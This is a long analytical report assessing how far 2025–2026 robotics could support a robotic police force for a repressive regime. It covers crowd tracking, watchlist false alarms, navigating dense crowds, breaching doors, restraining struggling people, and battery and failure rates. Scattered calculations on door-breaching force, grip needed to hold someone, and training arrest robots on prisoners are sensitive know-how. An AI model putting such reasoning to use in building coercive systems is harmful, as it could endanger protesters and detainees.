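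These are good results for such crowded scenes, though a tracker can score well on average and still leave some people almost untracked. FeatureSORT covered 832 of the 1,242 people in the test videos for at least 80% of their time in view, but covered 142 for 20% or less.

The benchmark is also easier than police work in several ways. The four test videos last just under three minutes in total. Someone who leaves the picture and returns counts as a new person, so the scores don't measure whether a system can recognize people after an absence. Tracking or missing people who sit or lie down doesn't affect the scores, so the woman sitting in the road would be excluded.

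Most people in these videos also walk in straight lines, which suits a Kalman filter. Song and colleagues compared methods of predicting movement, using the same detector and matching rules for each. The Kalman filter scored a HOTA of 64.5% on ordinary pedestrians but 47.0% on dancers, who change direction constantly and often dress alike. Their own method, which predicts each person's path from the movement of similar neighbours, scored 65.5% on the pedestrians and 59.7% on the dancers. People running from the police, like the dancers, probably change direction more often than ordinary pedestrians.

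The most useful evidence on overlap comes from *GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026). In footage of football stadium tunnels, the researchers' system matched 103 of 129 crossings by clearly visible people, but only 40 of 138 by people who were mostly behind others. To investigate, they drew virtual lines across MOT20 videos and checked whether trackers reported the right person crossing in the right direction at about the right time and place. On two of the videos, three standard trackers correctly reported 98–99% of crossings by people who were at least three-quarters visible, but only 39–47% of crossings by people who were less than a quarter visible. On two busier videos, the figure for the less visible group fell to 18–33%.

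BASE, a tracker its developers had tuned on MOT20, recovered 63–78% of the crossings by mostly hidden people. But it used later frames to fill gaps in earlier ones, and a robot following someone live can't wait for later frames.

Detection seems to be the main weakness. When He and colleagues replaced the detector's boxes with hand-drawn ones, their tracker recovered 173 of 180 crossings by mostly hidden people, up from 99. The hand-drawn boxes include body parts that the camera can't capture, so a real detector may never be that accurate. Appearance matching did not help one of the standard trackers, which recovered 81 crossings with it and 84 without it.

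### From inside the crowd

The best-known test of tracking from a robot uses *JRDB* (Martín, Patel and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 64 minutes of panoramic video and lidar measurements recorded with a wheeled robot indoors and in pedestrian areas. Devchich and colleagues also tested their tracker on another robot dataset, which averages 18 people per frame, and describe its crowds as roughly half as dense as JRDB's. That implies about 36 people per frame in JRDB, less than a third of the MOT20 figure.

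Scores are still far lower. The best camera-based HOTA on a December 2025 copy of JRDB's official leaderboard was 29.9%. *CylindTrack* (Deng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has since reported 31.1%. It fixed a problem specific to panoramic cameras, in which a person who walks behind the robot jumps from one edge of the picture to the other and the tracker often assigns them a new number. Devchich and colleagues reached 38.6% with lidar alone.

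| Data | Sensor position | People per frame | Highest HOTA | Highest IDF1 | Highest MOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT20, camera | Fixed, above the crowd | 116 | 66.4% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| JRDB, camera | On a wheeled robot | About 36 | 31.1% | 34.3% | 32.4% |
| JRDB, lidar | On a wheeled robot | About 36 | 38.6% | 38.0% | 43.4% |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the scores in a row don't all come from the same tracker and the lidar results use three-dimensional boxes. The gap between the robot and the fixed camera is too large to dismiss for those reasons, and it is especially clear in the identity switches. The lidar tracker made one switch for every 28 boxes it drew, while FeatureSORT made about one for every 410 on MOT20. People entering and leaving the scene can't explain all of the lidar tracker's switches, because 58% came in the middle of a person's track.

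Tracking doesn't seem to be much less accurate from legged robots than from wheeled ones. On QuadTrack, a set of panoramic videos from a walking quadruped, Deng and colleagues achieved a HOTA of 33.7%, and *Panoramic Scene Understanding* (2026) reports 36.1% for another tracker, OmniTrack++. But the scenes differ from those in JRDB, so this comparison is weak evidence.

The robot scores may understate what an enforcer could do, for two reasons. Deng and colleagues found gaps in the hand-drawn annotations where people overlap or cross the edge of the panorama, which makes it harder to train and score trackers there. More importantly, the benchmarks average over everybody in view, while a robot might have to follow only one person and could stay close to them. Staying close would help a great deal in an open street but much less in a packed square, where the person can slip through gaps that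 the robot can't.

### Wanted people and false alarms

So far the robot has known whom to follow. Searching for wanted people among strangers is harder, because most of the people it scans will be of no interest. Suppose 10,000 people pass a group of robots and 10 of them are wanted. The software flags 95% of wanted people and 1% of everyone else:

right alerts = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

wrong alerts = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

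share of alerts that are right = 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

About ten in every eleven alerts would point to somebody who isn't wanted. A police chief therefore can't use a single accuracy figure to work out how many alerts to believe. One such figure appears in AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), where the company SUPCON claims that its traffic robots recognise violations with at least 95% accuracy.

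The 1% false-alarm rate matters far more here than the 95% recognition rate, and good systems do much better than 1%. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live face recognition software used by London's Metropolitan Police. At one common setting, with a watchlist of 10,000 people, the software recognised 89% of the listed people who walked past and wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 others. If ten of 10,000 passers-by were on the watchlist, those rates would produce about nine correct alerts and two false ones. However, the police had positioned their cameras for face recognition, and a robot moving through a crowd would get worse pictures.

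The result also depends on how many people a regime wants, and mass repression is an easier recognition problem than finding a few suspects. If the regime wants 5,000 of the 10,000 because they all joined a banned march, even the software with the 1% error rate would give 4,750 right alerts and only 50 wrong ones.

### Weapons, aggression and surrender

An enforcer also has to judge what people are about to do. The evidence for this is much thinner than for tracking, and most of it comes from fixed equipment. In 2024, New York's police tested Evolv weapon scanners at subway stations. In 2,749 scans, the scanners gave 118 false alarms and detected 12 knives and no guns, so only about 9% of the alarms were correct, similar to the result of the calculation above.

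Software that detects guns in camera images has to rely on shape alone. In October 2025, an Omnilert system flagged a teenager's crisp packet as a gun at a school near Baltimore. School security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but armed police still came and handcuffed the teenager. The mistake would have been more dangerous if an armed robot had acted on the alert without human review.

Aggression is harder to define than a gun, and real examples are scarcer. *WIRED* reported in 2024 on a year-long trial of AI surveillance at Willesden Green, a London Underground station. The developers didn't have enough footage to train the software to recognise aggression directly, so they had it send an alert when people raised their arms. Raised arms are also the usual sign of surrender, so an armed robot with that rule could treat someone surrendering as an attacker.

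There seems to be no public benchmark comparable to MOT20 for recognising surrender. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones, but human operators recognised the gesture on their screens and decided not to attack. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that highly autonomous weapons, especially those that operate for long periods, will remain controversial until they can reliably recognise surrender.

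### The freezing robot

Once the robot has picked out the woman in the green coat, it has to reach her through the crowd. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) explains why this is difficult. A cautious planner works out the area that each nearby person might occupy over the next few seconds and looks for a path that avoids all of them. These areas grow as the planner predicts further ahead, because its predictions become less certain. If people are standing a metre apart, the areas merge once each has a radius of half a metre. The planner then finds no safe path, and the robot stops.

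*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze in a crowd even when it has everyone's exact path, unless its planner also accounts for cooperation. People get through crowds by walking towards gaps that open only when others turn a shoulder or slow down to let them pass. The paper also describes how a crowd can make a robot lose its position on the map by blocking its view of landmarks.

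Trautman and Krause's solution was to predict the paths of the robot and the people together, so that the planner could account for people making room. With Ma and Murray, they later tested this approach in 488 runs among real pedestrians and published the results in 2015. At about 0.8 people per square metre, their best planner performed about as well as a person operating the robot remotely. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

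In *Frozone* (2020), Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues had the robot predict where it might freeze and steer around that zone. They report that in simulation and indoor tests with wheeled robots, this reduced freezing by over 80% compared with earlier methods and raised success rates by up to 50% in difficult scenes.

A packed demonstration can reach four people per square metre, five times the density in the 2015 experiments. At that density, a robot may have no free space to steer into. All of these methods also depend on pedestrians preferring to let the robot past. Protesters can stop a robot that avoids contact just by standing still, without having to deceive its sensors. A robot that pushed its way through could easily knock people over or fall on them.

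### Help from fixed cameras and drones

The best reply to these problems is that a robot can use sensors other than its own. A city can put cameras on buildings and drones, track everyone from above, and send the robot the position of the person it is looking for. The robot would need its own camera only for the last few metres. The elevated cameras would avoid the robot's low viewpoint, and a person hidden from one camera may be in plain view of another. If three cameras each had an independent 45% chance of detecting someone who was mostly hidden, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. Real cameras often fail together, so the true gain would be smaller.

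*Syn2RealTrack* (2026) took second place in a 2026 tracking challenge that used several synchronised cameras whose exact positions were known. It scored a three-dimensional HOTA of 52.0%, and the winner scored about 56.5%. Both scores are well above the 38.6% for lidar on JRDB, but the comparison is rough because the two tests use different scenes.

The robot also has to work out which person in front of it the overhead system is tracking. If the reported position could be wrong by a metre in any direction, it could match about three people in a crowd of one per square metre, and about a dozen in a packed one. A description of the person's coat would narrow this down, unless many people are dressed alike.

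Fixed cameras have blind spots too. At the Hangzhou Marathon in November 2026, humanoids patrolled around a sports centre partly to cover areas that fixed surveillance missed, according to their maker, DEEP Robotics (Zhang, 2026, *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*). The combination therefore works best in places that a state has prepared in advance, such as stations, main squares and checkpoints, and worst in private buildings, where a regime may have no cameras and a drone overhead can't follow. If the woman in the green coat runs into an apartment block, the robot has to find her with its own sensors.

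## Handling objects and restraining people

A robot that has followed someone into an apartment block still has to open the door of the flat, take the phone or knife out of her hand, and get her downstairs. This depends on its hands and arms, and on the software that controls them. That software improved quickly in 2026. In their makers' own tests, the best systems now fold laundry, pack boxes and peel vegetables with few failures. But those tests didn't cover restraining a person who is trying to get loose.

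### From demonstration to movement

Demonstrations for imitation learning often come from teleoperation. Someone moves a pair of control arms or wears a virtual-reality headset, and the robot copies the movements while recording its camera images and joint positions. The person may repeat the same 10 to 30 seconds of activity hundreds of times. A cheaper method is to film people working with their hands, or to give them handheld grippers that record what they do.

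Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence learns from such recordings. The model starts as a network that has already learned from images and text, so it can connect the word "drawer" with the look of a drawer. The researchers then train it on recordings of robots at work. Roughly speaking, training adjusts the network to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over all the recordings:

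log p(next H movements | recent images and joint positions, instruction)

The network learns to give a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did next. It predicts actions for H time steps at once, a short sequence that engineers call an action chunk. At 50 commands a second, a one-second chunk contains 50 sets of joint targets. The robot often carries out only the first part before it looks again and predicts a new chunk.

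Demonstrators do the same task in different ways, so averaging their movements can fail. If half reach around a cup to the left and half to the right, the average path goes through the cup. π0.7 avoids this by starting each chunk of movement as random numbers and changing them step by step into one plausible movement. Ai and colleagues also labelled recordings by speed, quality and mistakes, so the model could learn from clumsy attempts and failures and still respond to a request for fast, high-quality work.

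Moving in precomputed chunks suits tasks where the object stays still. If a person pulls their wrist away at 2 m/s, it moves 20 cm in a tenth of a second, so a robot that commits to even a short movement may miss it. Engineers can make the robot look again sooner, but the model then has less time to compute each chunk.

### The best results of 2026

Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data, such as making espresso, folding boxes and peeling vegetables. The rates fall to 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to the model, it followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than its predecessors. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a shorter account for the public, describes a robot's attempt to load a sweet potato into an air fryer.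 The robot did not finish the job without help, but did much better when a person talked it through each step.

The model folded shirts with 80% success on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data. Ten expert teleoperators, also folding with those arms for the first time, managed 80.6% by remote control. They would presumably have succeeded almost every time with their own hands, so the result does not show that the model folds as well as people normally do.

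The highest success rates come from another company, Generalist, which announced its GEN-1 model in April 2026. After about an hour of robot data for each task, GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for the company's previous model. GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, against about 34 seconds for earlier systems, but the company gives no time for a human packer. GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts in a row. A robot that failed on 3.4% of shirts would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, and the company chose which runs to publish. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task.

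In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that can attempt a new task after one 3-to-12-second demonstration. Its success rate averaged 59% on ten simple tasks, and 83% after brief further training on five minutes of data per task. These rates are too low for most practical uses, but they suggest that teaching a robot a new skill may soon take little time and data, if somebody can demonstrate it.

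*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that controls a robot "from feet to fingertips". According to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026), it can operate a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, on the Apollo 2 humanoid. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that Google DeepMind's own figures still show slow and clumsy performance on the fiddliest tasks. In January 2026, Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, released a video of its Helix 02 model unloading and reloading a dishwasher, but one successful run doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

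Chinese laboratories are also training models on a large scale. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a July 2026 model from the electronics company Xiaomi that learned from more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories, and *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) cites Qwen-VLA, a model published in May for use across different tasks, places and robots. The amount of training data is weak evidence of skill. ByteDance's *GR-RL* (2025) offers better evidence, reporting that a robot threaded a lace through a shoe's eyelets with an 83.3% success rate.

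Nearly all these results come from the organisations that built the systems and chose the tasks. In *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025), University of Pennsylvania researchers tested an older Physical Intelligence model in their own laboratory, and it got a little over 40% of the way through a task on average. Newer models would probably do better, but the result shows how much performance can drop in someone else's laboratory. Promotional videos are even weaker evidence. *Marketing's Paradox*, an article from the automation trade association A3, complains that videos disclosing the robot's speed have given way to ones that resemble car commercials.

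### Brooks's argument about touch

In September 2025, Brooks argued that training humanoids on video of people at work, as Figure and Tesla were planning to do, would not make them dexterous. He accepted that end-to-end learning, in which a network learns every step from input to output, had transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language processing, but pointed out that engineers had carefully prepared the input in all three cases.

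Brooks argues that touch has no tradition of recording technology like those for sound, pictures and words, because nobody has worked out how to capture what a hand feels, store it and replay it. Software for speech, images and language builds on those older technologies, which let people elsewhere understand what was recorded. Before learning from a microphone's signal, speech software usually boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the sound into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, and divides each frame into frequency bands. Engineers developed much of this processing to send voices over telephone lines. Image networks receive pixels in a grid and look for the same patterns everywhere, so they recognise a cat in the corner as easily as one in the middle. Language models receive text in pieces, about 50,000 different ones for English, and GPT-3 converts each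 piece into 12,288 numbers.

He then argues that dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel forces through her muscles.

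The data used to train robots contain very little information about force and touch. Video shows how a hand moves but doesn't record how hard it presses, and teleoperators get only crude feedback from the robot. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who lists the robots' weaknesses as no force feedback at the wrist, no sense of touch, little finger control beyond opening and closing, and precision of about 1–3 cm. Robots can fold towels because that task doesn't require anything better. Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of skill. A standard policy maps what the robot currently senses to an immediate action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His company builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest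 in the question.

### How the argument has held up

Later results suggest that Brooks underestimated what robots can do without touch. π0.7 receives only camera images, joint positions and its instructions, yet it can slice a courgette and replace a bin bag. Brooks had cited Holson's "robot Olympics", a list of fifteen chores that an eight-year-old can do, to show how far robots fell short. Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported that it had solved several difficult tasks from that challenge by fine-tuning its latest model.

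Joint positions may partly explain this, because they carry some information about force. A robot's motor pulls its joint towards a target angle much like a spring, so an arm that stops short of its target has probably met resistance. This signal is crude compared with what a fingertip senses, but it may be enough to detect that a drawer is stuck.

The evidence on learning from video is mixed. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its models became able to transfer skills from human video to robots as the models grew. NVIDIA used computer-generated video to teach new behaviours to its older GR00T N1.5 model, which succeeded 38.3% of the time across twelve tasks, compared with 13.1% for its predecessor. NVIDIA reported success rates for individual behaviours ranging from 15% for moving a computer mouse to 90% for pressing a button.

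GEN-1 got its basic training without any robot data, from half a million hours of recordings of people wearing low-cost devices. These recordings are closer to what Brooks wanted than plain video is, even though GEN-1 may look like the clearest counterexample to his argument. Generalist records its human demonstrations with handheld grippers, so the demonstrators can feel the contact and adjust to it, even if the recording captures only part of what they feel. Generalist says that teleoperation produces slower, less fluid data partly because it lacks force feedback.

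Brooks's scepticism about human-like hands has held up better. All the robot arms in the π0.7 experiments used two-jawed grippers, a design that dates from the 1960s. He says no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Manufacturers are trying, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists new hands with 13 and 21 degrees of freedom. *Human2Dex* (2026), an example of what researchers now ask of such hands, tested two of them on six tasks, 20 times each, including moving a croissant, standing a bottle upright and opening a drawer.

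Robot hands are also getting touch sensors. Two weeks after Brooks's essay, Figure introduced a humanoid with fingertip sensors that the company says can detect three grams. Sharpa, which makes the hand on Apollo 2, claims more than 1,000 sensing points per fingertip. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes a model that converts vision and language into movement, so the model may not use touch data.

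### Opening a door

An ordinary unlocked door is no longer much of an obstacle for a robot, and π0.7 can drive through one. In a Boston Dynamics video from 2018, a quadruped with an arm opened a door while a man pushed the arm away with a hockey stick and dragged the robot back by a tether. An operator had driven the robot to the door and pointed its hand at the handle, but the robot did the rest by itself. The man was testing the robot, and somebody defending a flat would try much harder to stop it.

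Suppose the woman has pushed a 60 kg chest of drawers against a door that opens inwards. If the friction coefficient is 0.4, the robot has to push with at least

0.4 × 60 × 9.81 ≈ 235 newtons (N).

The door pushes back just as hard, and the robot will tip over backwards if the force exceeds

F = m·g·d / h,

where m is the robot's mass, h is the height at which it pushes, and d is how far its centre of mass is in front of its rear foot. An 80 kg robot that stands upright and pushes at a height of 1.1 metres, with d at 10 cm, can manage only 71 N. If it puts one foot well back, so that d is 50 cm, it can manage 357 N. It therefore has to brace itself as a person does when moving a sofa, which requires control of the legs and arms together.

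Police officers often break open locked doors with a metal ram that weighs about 16 kg. A robot with strong enough arms could swing one, and a heavy tracked machine could push the door in. A state that doesn't mind breaking doors therefore doesn't need a robot that can open them gently.

### Searching clothes and taking things away

Of these robot skills, the closest to a police search are handling zippers and taking money out of wallets, both of which Generalist's GEN-1.5 model can do. In one demonstration, a robot unzipped a pencil pouch and took money out of it. A coat pocket is harder to search because the robot can't see inside it and the person wearing the coat may move.

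A commenter on Brooks's essay raised the case of a woman who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that without touch, nobody can reach into a space they can't see, recognise the objects there, and pull out the right one. His example was the inside pocket of his bag. A police search poses the same problem, because an officer patting down a coat has to tell keys from a knife through the cloth.

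Clothing and flesh change shape when a robot touches them. In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, lists fabrics, bags and the human body among the things that are especially difficult for robots to handle, because it is hard to model, simulate or perceive how these things bend. A checkpoint can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring people to empty their pockets and walk through a scanner, but the robot would still have to handle anyone who refuses.

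Taking an object from someone's hand needs less skill if injuries don't matter. A strong robot arm can pull a phone away from almost anyone. To do it without breaking fingers, the robot has to sense how the person is holding it and loosen one finger at a time while she tries to close the others.

### Handcuffing someone who struggles

A shirt can fold in countless ways, but a person can deliberately resist the robot. They can notice that a gripper closes slowly, or that twisting towards the gap between its jaws loosens its hold, and then use that weakness again. A model could not learn to expect this from the shirts and boxes in the 2026 tests.

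The robot also has to limit its force. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published limits for robots that share a workspace with people, in the specification ISO/TS 15066, and in 2025 it included them in its revised industrial robot standard. The table gives the limits for some parts of the body. The limit for steady force applies when the robot presses or clamps a body part, and the limit for brief force applies when it knocks against someone who can move away.

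| Part of the body | Steady force | Brief force | Mass whose weight equals the steady force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 14 kg |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 21 kg |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 N | 300 N | 15 kg |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 16 kg |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 14 kg |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 22 kg |

If a two-jawed gripper squeezes the woman's wrist with the full 160 N, and the friction coefficient between jaw and skin is 0.5, friction can resist a pull of

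2 × 0.5 × 160 = 160 N.

If she weighs 70 kg, leans back until her centre of mass is 40 cm behind her feet, and pulls at a height of 1.1 metres, the formula used for the door gives a pull of about 250 N from her weight alone. Her wrist would slide through the jaws until her hand caught on them, and sweat would make it slide sooner. A robot might keep hold of her by squeezing harder, but it would then exceed the limit.

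Goldberg describes another way of holding things, called caging, in which the fingers surround an object so that it can move around but can't get out. Handcuffs work like this, since a closed cuff is too narrow for the hand to pass through and doesn't have to squeeze the wrist. Putting them on someone who is struggling is difficult because the robot has to control two moving arms while fitting a metal ring around each wrist. A purpose-built machine could make this easier with a padded hoop or a net. Some American police forces already use a handheld device called BolaWrap, which fires a cord that wraps around a person's legs, but a robot using it would still have to handle the person once they were tangled up.

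The limits also constrain how fast a robot can approach. The specification treats the chest as a mass of 40 kg behind a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. If an 80 kg robot strikes it as one rigid mass, the effective mass of the collision is

40 × 80 / (40 + 80) ≈ 26.7 kg,

and the highest speed that keeps the force below 280 N is

280 / √(26.7 × 25,000) ≈ 0.34 m/s.

That is about a quarter of normal walking speed. Soft padding would allow a higher speed, but a robot could hardly run into someone and knock them down within this limit.

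Human officers exceed these limits too. An 80 kg officer who kneels with half his weight on somebody's back presses with about 390 N, nearly twice the steady limit. The standard is meant for accidental contact with workers and sets its limits around the onset of pain, well below serious injury. A police robot would need separate limits based on injury, covering both the amount of force and how long it is applied. In 2020 the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck and back for more than nine minutes. A robot would also have to recognise that a person who stops struggling may not be breathing.

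Small failure rates also add up over an arrest. If an arrest has six steps, from catching the person to taking her away, and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, the whole arrest succeeds only 26% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 94% of the time. A robot can try again after dropping a shirt, but a person who gets free may run away or attack. In the interview, Goldberg contrasts warehouses, which can accept dropping perhaps 1% of parcels, with surgery, where a small error can be disastrous. An arrest is closer to surgery in this respect, at least for a police force that has to answer for injuries.

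### Learning to make arrests

A robot can learn to fold shirts by failing many times, but a failed arrest can injure someone. In simulation, it could practice arrests safely against a simulated opponent. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) trained simulated humanoids against each other until they learned to wrestle and tackle. But simulations can be inaccurate even about stair edges, and skin, muscle and loose clothing are harder to simulate.

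Research on care gives robots some experience of handling people who want help. *One Policy to Dress Them All* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that pulled sleeves onto 17 volunteers in 510 trials, covering 86% of the volunteer's arm on average. RIBA-II, a Japanese care robot from 2011, could lift a patient weighing up to 80 kg from the floor. A robot may therefore be able to carry away someone who sits down in the road, if the person stays limp, but neither machine had to handle someone who resisted.

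Police arrest training is a more direct source of data. Officers practise on colleagues who resist, usually without hurting them, and they could wear recording devices like those Generalist uses for household and factory work. Force-sensing gloves would capture information that body cameras miss. Volunteers in padded suits could then struggle against a slow, weak robot before anyone tried a strong one. This would be expensive, and people practising with colleagues probably don't fight as hard as someone facing prison. A regime that didn't mind injuries could train its robots on prisoners instead.

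## Running time and breakdowns

A robot capable of making an arrest would still need to be charged and working when called on. Most humanoid robots in 2026 run for two to four hours on a battery, and their makers have found workable ways around that limit. Breakdown rates are much harder to determine because companies publish hours worked and parts moved but rarely failures.

### Where the energy goes

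A robot's running time is the energy in its battery divided by the power it draws. Figure says the battery of its latest humanoid, Figure 03, stores 2.3 kilowatt-hours, and according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* a charge lasts about four hours. The average draw is therefore

2,300 / 4 = 575 watts.

Much of this power probably goes to staying upright. The Uncanny Squad's newsletter article *Autonomous Battery-Swapping System* relays a figure of about two hours of walking or four hours of standing per battery for the Walker S2, a humanoid from the Shenzhen company UBTech. If that is right, standing takes half as much power as walking, and a robot that only stands guard at a doorway needs a charged battery every four hours. The onboard computer also uses power, and a guard robot can't save much of it because it has to keep watching. NVIDIA's Jetson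 Thor, a computer for humanoids, can draw up to 130 watts, which would be over a fifth of Figure 03's average.

A bigger battery would lengthen running time, but carrying its weight would use up some of the extra energy. To run for 12 hours at 575 watts, Figure 03 would need 6.9 kWh. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a reasonable figure for a lithium-ion pack, that battery would weigh about 35 kg instead of 12 kg. The robot weighs about 60 kg now, so its legs would have to carry more than a third more weight.

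Heat limits hard physical work sooner than the battery does. A motor's torque rises roughly in proportion to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so gripping twice as hard produces four times the heat. Most robots can sustain high force only briefly, but holding a struggling person or pushing against a barricaded door could take minutes. Waterproofing a robot for rain makes the problem worse because the sealed casing traps heat.

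### Charging, swapping and taking turns

Agility Robotics has chosen fast charging. Its *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* promises 90 minutes of work from a 9-minute charge, while the current Digit 4 works only two minutes for every minute of charging. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5, il robot umanoide lavora 90 minuti con 9 di ricarica* calculates that this would allow just under 22 hours of work a day, but notes that the figures are targets and that the company hasn't disclosed the battery's capacity or how many charges it will last. If Digit 5 draws an average of 500 watts while working, each robot would need a power supply of at least 5 kilowatts to charge this fast.

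*UBTech Walker S2 Swaps Batteries Autonomously* (Price, 2025) reports that the Walker S2 can replace its own battery in under three minutes. The robot needs a swapping station stocked with charged batteries, which is easy to provide in a police station but harder on a street corner.

| Robot | Type | Running time | Recharging | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | Humanoid | About 4 hours | Charges wirelessly while another robot takes over | heise online, reporting on a company test |
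| Digit 5 | Humanoid | 90 minutes | 9 minutes | Maker's target; early access in 2027 |
| Walker S2 | Humanoid | About 2 hours walking, 4 standing | About 90 minutes, or a swap in under 3 | The Uncanny Squad, from an unnamed source; Price for the swap |
| Unitree G1 | Humanoid | About 2 hours | A person swaps the battery | Maker |
| Boston Dynamics Spot | Quadruped | About 90 minutes | Returns to a charging dock | Maker |
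| Unitree B2 | Quadruped | Over 5 hours unloaded, over 4 with 20 kg | A person swaps the battery | Maker |

None of these is an independent measurement. The running times are also for ordinary work, so a robot that has to run, climb or wrestle would need charging sooner.

### Measuring breakdowns

Two numbers describe how dependable a robot is. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is its average operating time before it needs repair or rescue:

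MTBF = operating hours / number of failures

Availability is the share of time a robot is fit for duty when it is needed. Leaving charging aside, it depends on how often the robot fails and how long each repair takes:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + average time out of service)

A robot that fails every 100 hours and is back in 25 has an availability of 80%. If failures strike at random and at a steady rate, the chance of getting through a shift of T hours without one is

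e^(−T / MTBF).

For an eight-hour shift and an MTBF of 100 hours, that is about 92%.

Humanoids have a disadvantage here, because they have many parts that all have to work. The Phantom MK-1, a military humanoid that also lacks waterproofing and enough battery life for large-scale use, has about 20 motors, and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* notes that each must function reliably. Suppose each motor has a 0.999 chance of surviving a shift. If they fail independently, the chance that all 20 survive is

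0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98,

so the motors alone would stop one shift in 50. Put another way, each motor has an MTBF of about 8,000 hours, but the set of 20 has one of only 400. Gears, cables, cameras, computers and batteries lower it further. Not every failure ends the shift, of course. A humanoid can stand guard with a dead finger, though probably not with a dead knee.

Makers of industrial robots claim a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 40,000 to 100,000 hours, according to Sickler's *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (2019). Those machines are fixed in place and do predictable work. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, a Carnegie Mellon report, extends the usual calculation so that the failure rate depends on operating conditions. This matters for an enforcer because a robot that fails once in 400 hours on a clean factory floor could fail far more often in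 sleet.

### How many robots one post needs

Keeping one robot on duty at all times takes more than one robot. On average, the number is

robots per post = (running time + charging time) / running time / availability.

With two hours of running, one hour of charging and 80% availability, this gives

(2 + 1) / 2 / 0.8 ≈ 1.9.

A three-minute battery swap would reduce the figure to about 1.3. Better batteries would hardly reduce it further, so nearly all the remaining gain would have to come from fewer breakdowns or faster repairs. If availability were only 54%, the original figure would rise to 2.8.

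The formula gives an average for a large force that can share its spares. An isolated post needs more robots per post. With two robots, both are fit for duty 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). For another 32% of the time, one works alone and has to leave the post for an hour in every three. In total, the post is empty about 15% of the time, or three and a half hours a day. A third robot cuts this to 4%, and a fourth to 1%.

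On these numbers, robots still compare well with people. A week has 168 hours, so a round-the-clock post takes at least 4.2 guards on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. Limited battery life is therefore a weak reason to think robots can't replace guards. But the calculation leaves out mechanics and operators, and it depends on availability figures that few makers have published for humanoids.

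### Ground robots in the field, up to 2005

The best public failure data for mobile robots are over twenty years old. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot in military trials and urban search and rescue, including the search of the World Trade Center ruins. The mean time between failures was between 6 and 20 hours. At those rates, a robot has a 26% to 67% chance of completing an eight-hour shift without a failure. One of the studies recorded 35 failures in 32 days.

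The causes of failure varied widely. Half the failures in one study came from effectors, the parts a robot uses to move or to act on things, while 54% in another came from the control system. Carlson and Murphy also blame short radio range, too little bandwidth for video, and designs that suited only a narrow range of conditions. Many failures were minor. Carlson found in her thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), that people could repair two thirds of the failures from two of the studies on the spot. But in a third study, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until somebody repaired it.

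*Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) covered 15 robots over three years and reported an MTBF of 24 hours and an availability of 54%. By the formula above, the average failure put a robot out of service for about 20 hours.

Motors, batteries and computers have improved greatly since then, so these figures are weak evidence about a robot built in 2026. But the old machines were mechanically much simpler than a humanoid and didn't have to balance. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of humanoids that records every failure and how long each repair took.

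### Factories and warehouses in 2025 and 2026

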